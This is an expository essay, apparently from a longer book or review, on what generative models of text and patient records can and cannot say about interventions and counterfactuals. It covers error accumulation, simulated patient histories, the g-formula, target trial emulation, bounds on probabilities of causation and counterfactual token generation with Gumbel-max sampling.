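Experiments show that a language model's earlier output influences its later output, often for the worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers put wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers and checked its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even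 if that total was wrong. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still reduced the accuracy of very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may ignore their earlier answers, since their reasoning never referred to them. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, so the second explanation could account for at least part of the result.

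A smaller experiment tested whether outside information can correct such an error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the records in a long list as it processed them, without reasoning first. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's own last answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the correct number, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two steps. The reminder worked like an informative observation in the slot-machine example, though the experiment covered only one small model on one simple task.

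Neither experiment tests self-delusion directly, because the models had all the information they needed to answer correctly. A direct test would need a fact that the people in the training data knew and the model doesn't, like the padlock's changing digits. The results for reasoning models are therefore encouraging but don't show that reinforcement learning removes the error in general.

Such training is also limited in what it can correct. An agent that has run thousands of commands and seen the results has good evidence about what its commands do. But it has never given a drug to randomly chosen patients, so its predictions about the drug may still be based on records in which doctors decided who received it.

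## Simulated patient histories and target trial emulation

Doctors choose treatments based on factors that often also affect how patients fare afterwards, which makes it hard to draw causal conclusions from health records. A growing number of generative models are trained on these records. They generate a patient's history one event at a time, as a language model generates text one token at a time. Whether the simulated histories can show a treatment's effect depends on what the records contain and the order in which the model samples events.

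### Histories written event by event

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) present one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on the records of about 403,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its tokens are mostly diagnoses, each with the person's age when it was first recorded. Given a person's history so far, the model estimates a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. These rates determine what happens next and when. If they add up to 0.002 per day, the next event comes after 500 days on average, and a disease that accounts for a quarter of the total has a one-in-four chance of being that event. The program draws an event and a waiting time, adds them to the history and repeats.

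The researchers simulated the later lives of more than 63,000 other participants from their records up to age 60. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, and so did the differences between heavier and lighter smokers. Individual histories were much harder to predict. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

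These simulations are predictions, which sit on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. Simulated smokers have the diets, jobs and incomes that smokers tend to have, so changing "smoker" to "never smoked" in the prompt changes those too. Nobody can use Delphi-2M to study a drug, because its inputs don't include prescriptions. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating its learned dependencies as causes that someone could use to change a person's future health.

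The paper's own analysis supports this caution. UK Biobank combines hospital records, GP records and questionnaires, but not every source is available for every participant. The model predicts diseases that appear only in hospital records about ten times as often for people who already have another hospital record. This difference partly reflects real illness and partly reflects which participants had hospital data available. Recruitment causes another distortion. Participants joined between the ages of about 40 and 70 and had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality jumps from zero at that point, and an analysis can wrongly attribute the jump to something else the study recorded at the same time.

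### Editing a blood test

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*. They trained a similar model on more than 400 million entries, including prescriptions and laboratory results, from over 300,000 patients at the University of Tokyo's hospital. They then changed one value in the record of each patient admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, a year not in the training data, and had the model continue the record for seven days.

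For 195 admissions, they added 5, 10 or 15 years to the patient's age. For 184, they raised C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, by 50 to 200 mg/L. For 183, they raised creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, by 1 to 5 mg/dL. They ran 256 simulations of each edited record and estimated the probability of an event as the share of simulations in which it occurred.

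Nobody can observe what happens to a patient with an edited record, so the researchers checked whether each outcome changed in the direction that medical knowledge suggests. Higher CRP should go with more deaths, more long stays and more use of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Higher creatinine should go with more deaths and long stays but less remdesivir, since guidelines advised caution in patients with poor kidney function. The simulations followed these patterns, although not every change was statistically significant. Raising age led to more simulated deaths, most clearly when 15 years were added. The researchers had also expected more remdesivir use and long stays, but neither changed consistently. They suggest that the model may have been right, because the patients were already old and infection-control rules kept even mild cases in hospital. That is plausible, but if unexpected results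 can be explained this way afterwards, the check can hardly show that a model is wrong.

A bigger problem is that most of the expectations on the list are associations. Patients with high CRP die more often because a severe infection both raises CRP and kills people. A model that has learned only how often patients with each CRP level die will therefore pass the check. Lowering the CRP value in a simulated history makes the model generate a future for the kind of patient who usually has the lower value, usually someone with a milder infection. For a real patient, a drug that lowered CRP without affecting the infection might not help at all.

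The fall in remdesivir use is more plausibly a causal effect, since doctors see the creatinine value and act on it. But patients with poor kidney function differ from others in many ways that could also influence a prescription, and the check doesn't separate these influences.

Akagi and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only a few variables, one at a time, that they studied a single disease, and that some of the patients had earlier records in the training data. Most importantly, they did not simulate alternative treatments, which they say "requires robust causal simulation modeling", and they note that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate such simulations. They call their results counterfactual, but editing a patient's record can't show what would have happened to that patient without further assumptions.

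### A treatment for the sickest patients

A made-up hospital shows how a model can pass this kind of check and still get a treatment backwards. Of its patients, 40% are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug helps everyone. It lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Out of 1,000 patients, these numbers die:

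| Group | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 360 | 108 |
| Severe, untreated | 40 | 16 |
| Mild, treated | 60 | 3 |
| Mild, untreated | 540 | 54 |

Suppose a model learns these records perfectly. If a user changes a patient from mild to severe, the simulated risk of death rises from 9.5% to 31% and the chance of receiving the drug rises from 10% to 90%. Both changes agree with medical knowledge, so the model passes this check. If the user instead samples histories that include the drug, 111 of every 420 patients die (26%), compared with 70 of every 580 (12%) among histories without it. The drug appears to more than double the risk of death, even though it saves lives.

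The same model can also give the right answer if the program draws the events in this order:

1. Draw the patient's severity without mentioning any treatment. The result is "severe" 40% of the time.
2. Overwrite the treatment. Whatever the model would have written there, the program puts in the treatment under study.
3. Draw the outcome, given both the severity and the new treatment.

This sets the treatment instead of selecting patients who received it:

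P(death | do(drug)) = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.22

The drug therefore prevents 7 deaths per 100 patients. If the treatment comes first and the model fills in the severity, the rates are again 26% and 12%, because 86% of the simulated patients on the drug are severe cases, compared with 7% of the others. Generating complete histories and keeping only those that include the drug gives the same result.

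A model trained on records in chronological order is well suited to the correct procedure, since severity comes before treatment in the record. But if doctors judge severity at the bedside and never write it down, there is no severity entry to draw in the first step. Overwriting the treatment then leaves the model to infer severity from the drug, and the answers are again 26% and 12%.

### The g-formula

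When there is only one treatment decision, the three steps carry out back-door adjustment by simulation. In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins introduced the g-formula, which extends the calculation to treatments that doctors revise as a patient's condition changes.

Suppose doctors observe a patient's condition l₀, choose a treatment a₀, observe the new condition l₁ and choose again. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole history is

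P(l₀) P(a₀ | l₀) P(l₁ | l₀, a₀) P(a₁ | l₀, a₀, l₁) P(Y | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁)

The second and fourth factors describe how doctors choose treatments. The g-formula removes them, fixes the treatments and averages over the conditions:

P(Y | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(l₀) P(l₁ | l₀, a₀) P(Y | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁)

The sum runs over all values of l₀ and l₁. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a model of how the patient's condition changes, fit a model of the outcome, and then simulate patients forward with the treatments fixed. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, such models already generate histories in much the same way. The review also warns that differences between simulated histories may reflect undocumented treatments or how doctors selected patients for treatment.

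Drawing each condition at the right moment matters because a patient's later condition is both a result of the first treatment and a reason for the second. Suppose 50% of severe patients are still severe on the second day if they receive a drug on the first day, and 75% if they don't. With or without the drug, 40% of those still severe die, as do 10% of the others. The drug then reduces deaths from 32.5% to 25%. An analyst who compares only patients in the same condition on the second day finds no effect, because the drug works by changing that condition. But the analyst can't ignore the second day's condition if doctors use it to choose the next treatment. The g-formula handles both problems by drawing that condition after the first treatment and before the next one.

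Weighting is an alternative that needs no simulated patients. Each real patient counts as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. In the made-up hospital, each treated mild patient counts as 10 people and each treated severe patient as about 1.1. The 420 treated patients then represent all 1,000, and their 111 deaths become 108 / 0.9 + 3 / 0.1 = 150, which again gives a death rate of 15%.

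Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) apply the g-formula to intensive care in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*. The treatment is staying in intensive care, and a strategy is a rule for when to discharge someone. For each 12-hour period, their program draws whether the patient dies. If the patient survives, it draws new measurements and uses the rule, instead of the doctors' decision, to determine whether the patient is discharged. The researchers also check how often real decisions agreed with the rule. A rule that keeps patients much longer than doctors do is difficult to evaluate, because most patients leave before their outcomes under the rule can be observed. Discharge was also not sharply defined as a treatment, since about 12% of discharged patients returned within a day.

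### Accurate forecasts that miss the effect

The g-formula's estimates depend on the quality of the fitted models it uses, and a model can forecast accurately without having learned the effect of a treatment. *Beyond Low Error* (Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski, 2026) shows this with a tumour-growth simulator often used to compare such models. The treatment history depends on tumour size, which is available to the models, so unrecorded severity doesn't explain why they can fail to learn the effect.

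They tested thirteen published models, including one that carries out the g-formula with a neural network. In a widely used version of the test, each treatment plan contains a single dose over five days, and the choice of plan accounts for only 5.5% of the variation in tumour size. Using the last observed size as the prediction, regardless of the plan, beat ten of the thirteen models. When the researchers assigned both treatments at random on each day, the plans accounted for 21.5% of the variation, and this method did badly.

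Even in this better test, the largest tumours dominated the average error. Zmysłowski and colleagues therefore divided the cases into ten groups by tumour size and measured how well each model predicted the differences between plans. In each of the five groups with the smallest tumours, twelve of the thirteen models did worse than someone who assumed that every plan had the same result.

A test with a known answer can also be too easy. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) generates 20,000 living artificial patients twice, once with drugs for high blood pressure and once without. In one version of the test, each patient appears in only one group, assigned effectively at random by a scrambled form of their identification number. Success would show that a model can learn an effect from something like a randomised trial, but not that it can do so when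 doctors choose whom to treat.

### Specifying the trial

Epidemiologists faced these problems long before anyone simulated histories with neural networks, and many now use target trial emulation. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy it item by item with existing records. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, using British GP records linked to hospital and death records. Their emulation for beta-blockers, which slow the heart, has these items:

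| Item | Emulated trial |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 40 to 80, diagnosed with heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly, and no beta-blocker in the past year |
| Treatment strategies | Start a beta-blocker this month, or don't start one and continue with usual care |
| Assignment | What patients actually started, with statistical adjustment in place of randomisation |
| Time zero | Enrolment, when patients meet the criteria and fall into one of the two groups |
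| Follow-up | From time zero until death, loss of contact or two years |
| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| Contrast | The effect of starting a beta-blocker, whether or not the patient keeps taking it |

A new emulated trial started every month for five years, and a patient could enter more than one. The trials excluded recent users because people who have taken a drug for years are those who survived and tolerated it. The eligibility rules used only information available at time zero, as in a real trial.

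Choosing the wrong time zero can make a useless drug appear to save lives. Suppose 1,000 people receive a diagnosis and 100 of them die in the first month, before any doctor prescribes the drug. Half of the 900 survivors then start it. The drug has no effect, and 45 people in each half die during the rest of the year. An analyst who counts from diagnosis and classifies everyone who ever took the drug as treated finds 45 deaths among 450 treated patients, or 10%. The untreated group includes the early deaths, so it has 145 deaths among 550 patients, or 26%. This error is called immortal time bias because patients had to survive the first month to be treated, so no treated patient could have died during it. If the analyst instead counts from when the drug becomes available, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

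Simulated histories can reproduce the same mistake. If a user generates complete histories from diagnosis and sorts them by whether they contain a prescription, every simulated patient with a prescription must have survived long enough to get one. A simulation that starts at time zero and applies a treatment rule to patients who are still alive avoids this mistake.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial about when to start dialysis. The study found hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. A hazard ratio of 1 means that an event occurs at the same rate in both groups. Traditional analyses that introduced timing and survivor biases reversed the association.

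### How closely emulations match trials

In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss report how the RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the approach by using American insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised trials of medicines. The team registered every protocol before analysing the results and matched patients on more than 100 earlier characteristics. The correlation between the emulated and the real effects was 0.82, and 66% of the emulated estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. The second figure matters because a correlation can be high even if every emulation exaggerates the benefit to the same degree.

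Adjustment sometimes brought the emulation much closer to the trial's result. LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for cardiovascular events, and its emulation gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after. In other cases adjustment didn't help. The heart-failure trial PARADIGM-HF found a hazard ratio of 0.80, while its emulation gave 0.95 before adjustment and 1.02 after.

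These trials were favourable cases because the project chose them partly for having treatments, outcomes and main confounders that the claims data recorded. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy most closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team defined "closely" only after seeing the results, so this split is weaker evidence than the overall figure.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the trials and their emulations addressed slightly different questions. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 of the pairs in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*. Three design differences accounted for nearly all the variation beyond chance. Some trials began treatment in hospital, where claims data don't record it. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, which doctors wouldn't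 normally do. Others tested drugs that take a long time to work, while patients outside trials often stop taking them early. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and because they considered ten candidate explanations for only 29 pairs, some of the fit may be due to chance.

Agreement was weaker in a wider collection of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, or 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulations' estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trials', but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both the size and the statistical significance of the effect.

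Even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because researchers usually run an emulation when they already know the trial's result, and they may not publish an emulation that disagrees with it. Emulations rarely predict a trial's result in advance. RCT-DUPLICATE made two such predictions, and both agreed with the trials, although one of the trials was too small to be very informative. Fan and colleagues mention a prominent case in which a later trial of treatment for older heart-attack patients contradicted an earlier emulation.

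### Using a history generator to find similar patients

A generative model can help with an emulation without simulating anyone's future. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* with ReClaim, a model they trained on 43.8 billion medical events from more than 200 million Americans. For comparison, they retrained Delphi, the type of model behind Delphi-2M, on the same claims database. They report that ReClaim reduced systematic bias in a target trial emulation by 72% on average relative to the retrained Delphi.

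The emulation compared three classes of diabetes drugs among 7,246 people. ReClaim turned each person's history before treatment into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers used the embedding alongside the usual variables, such as age, sex, illnesses and other medicines, to estimate each person's propensity score. This score is the probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, given the person's record. They then matched people with similar scores who had taken different drugs.

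They measured the remaining bias with negative control outcomes, the kind of check that Lin and colleagues used to detect user drift. The expected absolute systematic error summarises how far the matched groups differ on these outcomes, and 0 would mean no systematic error:

| Comparison | Usual variables | With Delphi | With ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
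| GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Delphi's embeddings hardly helped, so ReClaim's improvement over the usual variables alone is about as large as its improvement over Delphi. Part of ReClaim's advantage may come from its inputs, which included procedures, medicines and costs. The researchers gave Delphi little besides diagnoses and demographic data.

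The 72% figure describes bias on these control outcomes only. Ma and colleagues did not compare the drugs' estimated psychiatric effects, which were the subject of the emulation, with a randomised trial. A confounder that affects psychiatric outcomes but not the control outcomes would go undetected. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that a detailed history contains information about confounders that a standard list of variables misses.

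### Beta-blockers and digoxin

Fan and colleagues did compare their emulations with trials, and the results were poor. Trials show that beta-blockers reduce deaths in this kind of heart failure, while digoxin, an older heart drug, made no difference to deaths in its main trial. The researchers compared people who started each drug with people who didn't, using four methods of adjustment. One was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which read each patient's full earlier record. Another was targeted maximum likelihood, which combines a model of who receives treatment with a model of who dies. The table shows the relative risk or rate of death over two years for the emulations, where a figure below 1 favours the drug:

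| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| No adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Transformer | 1.16 | 1.44 |

No method found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all of them made digoxin look harmful. The methods describe slightly different groups of patients, which may explain why their results differ but doesn't easily explain why they all err in the same direction. A recent trial of digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin, also found no sign of increased deaths.

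To find out whether the methods themselves were at fault, the researchers kept the real patients' characteristics but simulated who received treatment and who died. Five chronic conditions influenced both, and the true relative effect was 0.61. With all five conditions available, the three conventional methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When two conditions were left out, weighting gave 0.78 and targeted maximum likelihood 0.75. The Transformer gave 0.64 in both cases because the pat records it used still contained the omitted conditions.

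So the methods worked when the records contained the confounders, which suggests that the real records lacked an important one. Heart failure severity is a likely candidate. More than 95% of patients had no recorded grade for their symptoms on the standard scale, and most had no recorded measurement of how well the heart pumps. A history generator trained on the same records would lack the same information, and overwriting the treatment in the right order couldn't supply it.

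The choice of comparison probably matters too. Ma and colleagues compared people who were all starting a diabetes drug, and such people tend to be at a similar stage of illness. People who start a heart drug may differ much more from those who don't. Fan and colleagues suggest that comparing two active treatments could reduce the problem, though this answers a different question from whether to treat at all.

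Better data would address the gap more directly. Harvard Chan School's *New Publication in NEJM AI* describes an editorial arguing that AI tools can improve how researchers extract data from health records for trial emulation. If doctors' notes mention how breathless a patient was, a language model might recover some of the missing information about severity. Researchers could then adjust for it, or sample it before they set the treatment in a simulated history.

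## Counterfactuals about a single person or text

If the hospital records contained every confounder, they would give the average effect of a treatment, as would a perfect randomised trial. But even a perfect trial can leave completely open whether a particular patient recovered because of the treatment.

### Half recover either way

In an invented trial with a huge number of patients, 50% recover with the treatment and 50% recover without it. Every patient belongs to one of four groups:

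| Group | With treatment | Without treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers anyway | Recovers | Recovers | a |
| Helped | Recovers | Doesn't recover | h |
| Harmed | Doesn't recover | Recovers | d |
| Never recovers | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | n |

In the treated arm, a + h = 0.5, and in the untreated arm, a + d = 0.5. Nobody is in both arms, so the trial gives no further constraints. So h = d = 0.5 − a, and since a can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so can h, the share of patients helped. At one extreme the treatment affects nobody, and at the other it helps half of the patients and harms the other half. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without the treatment is h / 0.5, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

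Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general bounds. With p₁ for the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ for the rate without it,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Narrowing this range requires more data or more assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means the treatment never harms anyone. Then d = 0 and h = p₁ − p₀, so in the example the treatment would affect nobody.

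Sometimes the bounds are informative. If an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease and there is no confounding, more than half of the exposed people who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility.

Records of what people choose for themselves can add information that a trial lacks. Suppose that, outside the trial, half of the population takes the treatment and everyone recovers, including those who decline it. Together with the trial's results, these records prove that the treatment helps half of the population and harms the other half, and that people choose correctly.

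Even both kinds of data may not be enough. Xia and colleagues describe an imaginary casino that guesses which of three slot machines a customer will play. It sets an average payout on that machine, a good one on another and a bad one on the third. Customers win 40% of the time on every machine, whether they choose it or somebody assigns it at random. Yet those who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. A casino where every machine pays out 40% of the time would produce the same data, but switching machines there would not change a customer's chance of winning.

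### Infer, change, predict

Given a full structural causal model, Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the hidden background factors, or noise, from what happened in this case.
2. Change the action and leave everything else as it was.
3. Predict the outcome again, using the inferred noise.

Plečko and colleagues write that one can think of a fixed value of the background factors as an individual. In the trial, the background factor is the patient's group. Suppose that 30% of patients recover anyway, 20% are helped by the treatment, 20% are harmed by it and 30% never recover. A treated patient who recovered must belong to one of the first two groups, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Of these two groups, only the first would have recovered without the treatment, so the probability that this patient would have done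 so is 60%. Skipping the first step would give 50%, the rate for a new patient about whom nothing is known. The 60% depends on the assumed shares, which the trial doesn't determine.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows why the first step matters with the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for regular scans. A court wants to know how likely it is that the scans would have saved her. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably more aggressive than that of someone who died two years later, so the scans would have been less likely to save her. Simulating new patients with and without scans would ignore this evidence.

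Someone who edits a prompt and runs it again changes the action and predicts the outcome without first inferring the hidden details of the original case. The model draws new random numbers and fills in those details afresh, so two simulated histories can each be plausible and still describe patients with different cancers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the result of skipping this inference "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

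Adding the real outcome to the prompt gives the model useful information. But the correct answer still depends on how the same person's outcomes with and without the treatment are related, and no patient record contains both.

### Holding a language model's noise fixed

The recipe is easier to apply to text that a language model wrote, because the hidden noise is the random numbers that picked each token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking. If it reuses the original random numbers, it might write that purple is the colour of lavender.

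To reuse the noise, one has to specify how it picks a token. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a method for simulated patients that Chatzi and colleagues later applied to language models. Every possible token v gets its own random number g, and the token with the highest score wins:

token = argmaxᵥ [log p(v) + gᵥ], where gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ)

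Each uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, so gᵥ follows a Gumbel distribution. This ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

Take a model with only three possible tokens after "In the morning Ana drank". Someone changes "morning" to "evening", which changes the probabilities, and keeps the noise:

| Token | Noise | Morning probability | Morning score | Evening probability | Evening score |
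|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.21** | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| tea | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| juice | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.3 | **0.20** |

The model wrote "coffee" in the morning version. With the same noise, it would have written "juice" in the evening version, even though tea is the most likely evening drink.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can recreate the noise exactly. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, handle text whose noise nobody saved. For each token in the text, their algorithm draws a winning score for that token and lower scores for all the others, then subtracts the log-probabilities to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so the text has a range of possible counterfactuals. If all we know is that the model wrote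 "coffee", the evening version is "coffee" with probability 40%, "tea" with 39% and "juice" with 21%.

### Same samples, different counterfactuals

A sampler could instead use a single random number between 0 and 1. In the morning, a number below 0.5 gives coffee, one from 0.5 to 0.8 gives tea, and a higher one gives juice. In the evening, the boundaries move to 0.2 and 0.7. This sampler produces each drink exactly as often as the Gumbel-max sampler does, and so does one that lists juice before tea. But they disagree about what would have followed "evening" if the model wrote "coffee" after "morning":

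| Method | coffee | tea | juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| One number, order coffee, tea, juice | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One number, order coffee, juice, tea | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| New random numbers | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Oberst and Sontag use a similar example to show that no amount of data can distinguish such mechanisms. They prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change only if the intervention multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the old one's. Changing "morning" to "evening" multiplies the probability of tea by 1.67 and that of juice by 1.5, so "tea" can't become "juice" under Gumbel-max. With the single-number sampler that lists tea before juice, a third of the "tea" cases would become "juice".

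Stability can be the wrong assumption. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 20% and 60%. Doctors may know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, but stability allows a "bad" outcome with treatment for an untreated patient whose outcome was "better". Haugh and Singal also show that mechanisms other than Gumbel-max are stable, and they recommend calculating the range of answers across all the mechanisms that fit. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel-max is the only option under the further assumption that each token's score is its log-probability plus independent noise from one common distribution.

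For a language model, a developer can determine what the counterfactual text is by choosing the sampler. If the program uses Gumbel-max and saves its noise, the counterfactual text is what the program would have produced with the same noise. This approach doesn't work for a patient, because nobody can look up the corresponding mechanism.

### What the method reveals about models

Keeping the sampling noise fixed helps researchers separate the effect of a change from chance variation. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and generated a counterfactual for each. About 55% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details differed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308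 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed a person's sex and reused the same sampling noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose. This reveals a bias in the model that doesn't show up in the medians, but it is not evidence about what real people would earn.

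Reusing noise token by token can also miss the meaning of a choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, option 2 is to confront a lion. Reusing the noise makes the previously chosen token more likely, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to confront the lion. Pona and colleagues instead infer that the agent was cautious and carry that over to the new scene. This gave more consistent results in their tests, but a person or another model has to decide which categories, such as caution, matter.

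An agent's results also depend on noise in its environment. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays the agent's own noise exactly but has to estimate the environment's noise with a separate model, so the accuracy of the counterfactual depends on that model.

### Digital twins of named people

A digital twin here is a model of one person, built from that person's records or answers. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) uses twins to predict how effective people will find a message.

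Suppose two digital twins of a woman called Maria both answer hundreds of questions exactly as she does. Both also correctly predict that Maria, who uses the coaching app, will exercise. But one predicts that she would still exercise without the app, and the other predicts that she wouldn't. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

Recovering the sampling noise from something Maria wrote wouldn't help. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies noise recovery to student writing, using a language model in place of the process that produced the text. The recovered numbers describe how the model could have produced an essay and needn't correspond to anything in the student. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) makes the same point about images, whose recovered hidden states are properties of the model.

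Medical digital twins often skip the inference step. *An Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twin Generator for In Silico Clinical Trial Simulation* (Farzi, Michopoulou and colleagues, 2026) simulates how dementia might develop with or without statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. From a certain visit onwards, the program simulates the patient with new noise, much as the g-formula does. The researchers call the results counterfactual, but the simulation doesn't use what later happened to the patient. They state the causal assumptions they need and acknowledge that they can't exclude unmeasured confounding in the real records.

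Carrying out all three steps doesn't protect against a poor model of the patient either. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hid blood sugar and diabetes from the model. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under a new treatment policy. That policy was actually worse than the existing one. In one such case, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The researchers propose using the method to find cases for experts to review, and a doctor reading the full record could have spotted this error.

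A randomised trial among people with the same record could give better evidence about Maria's response. If 95% of them exercised with the app and 5% without it, the bounds would imply that the app gets between 90% and 95% of them to exercise. A claim about Maria would then be fairly safe. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the share would lie between 10% and 50%, and the twin could provide little information about her in particular. Switching the app on and off at random for Maria would be a more direct test, provided that its effects wear off between periods. It would show how she responds on average, but not whether the app was the reason she exercised on a particular day.

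## What language models learn from reports of experiments

The models in the coaching-app and hospital examples learned from records of what people did and what happened to them. Language models also train on journal articles, textbooks and news stories, and much of this text describes experiments. A model trained on the Illinois wellness study's participation records would learn only that participants went to the gym about twice as often as non-participants. A model trained on the published paper could also learn that inviting employees made no difference to their gym visits. Learning from reported experiments is the strongest reply to the argument that a model trained only to predict can't answer questions about interventions.

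### Learning from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive data from observational data. A model learns passively if it doesn't choose the actions in its training data. Those actions may still be interventions, just as a trial's results are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what observational data can determine, so it doesn't rule out learning an effect from the description of an experiment.

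A model can also learn passively how to experiment. In one simple test, five variables influence one another in a pattern that changes with every game. An expert sets each variable in turn, watches what happens to the others, then uses the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Researchers trained a neural network to imitate records of this expert. Variable D never affected variable E in training, but in some test games it was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than those of rules based on correlations.

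The network succeeded because it could act on the real system during the test. Follow-up experiments showed that observing the variables alone was not enough. A language model that simulates a patient has no real patient to experiment on, so if it writes both an experiment and the result, the result is another sample from what it has already learned.

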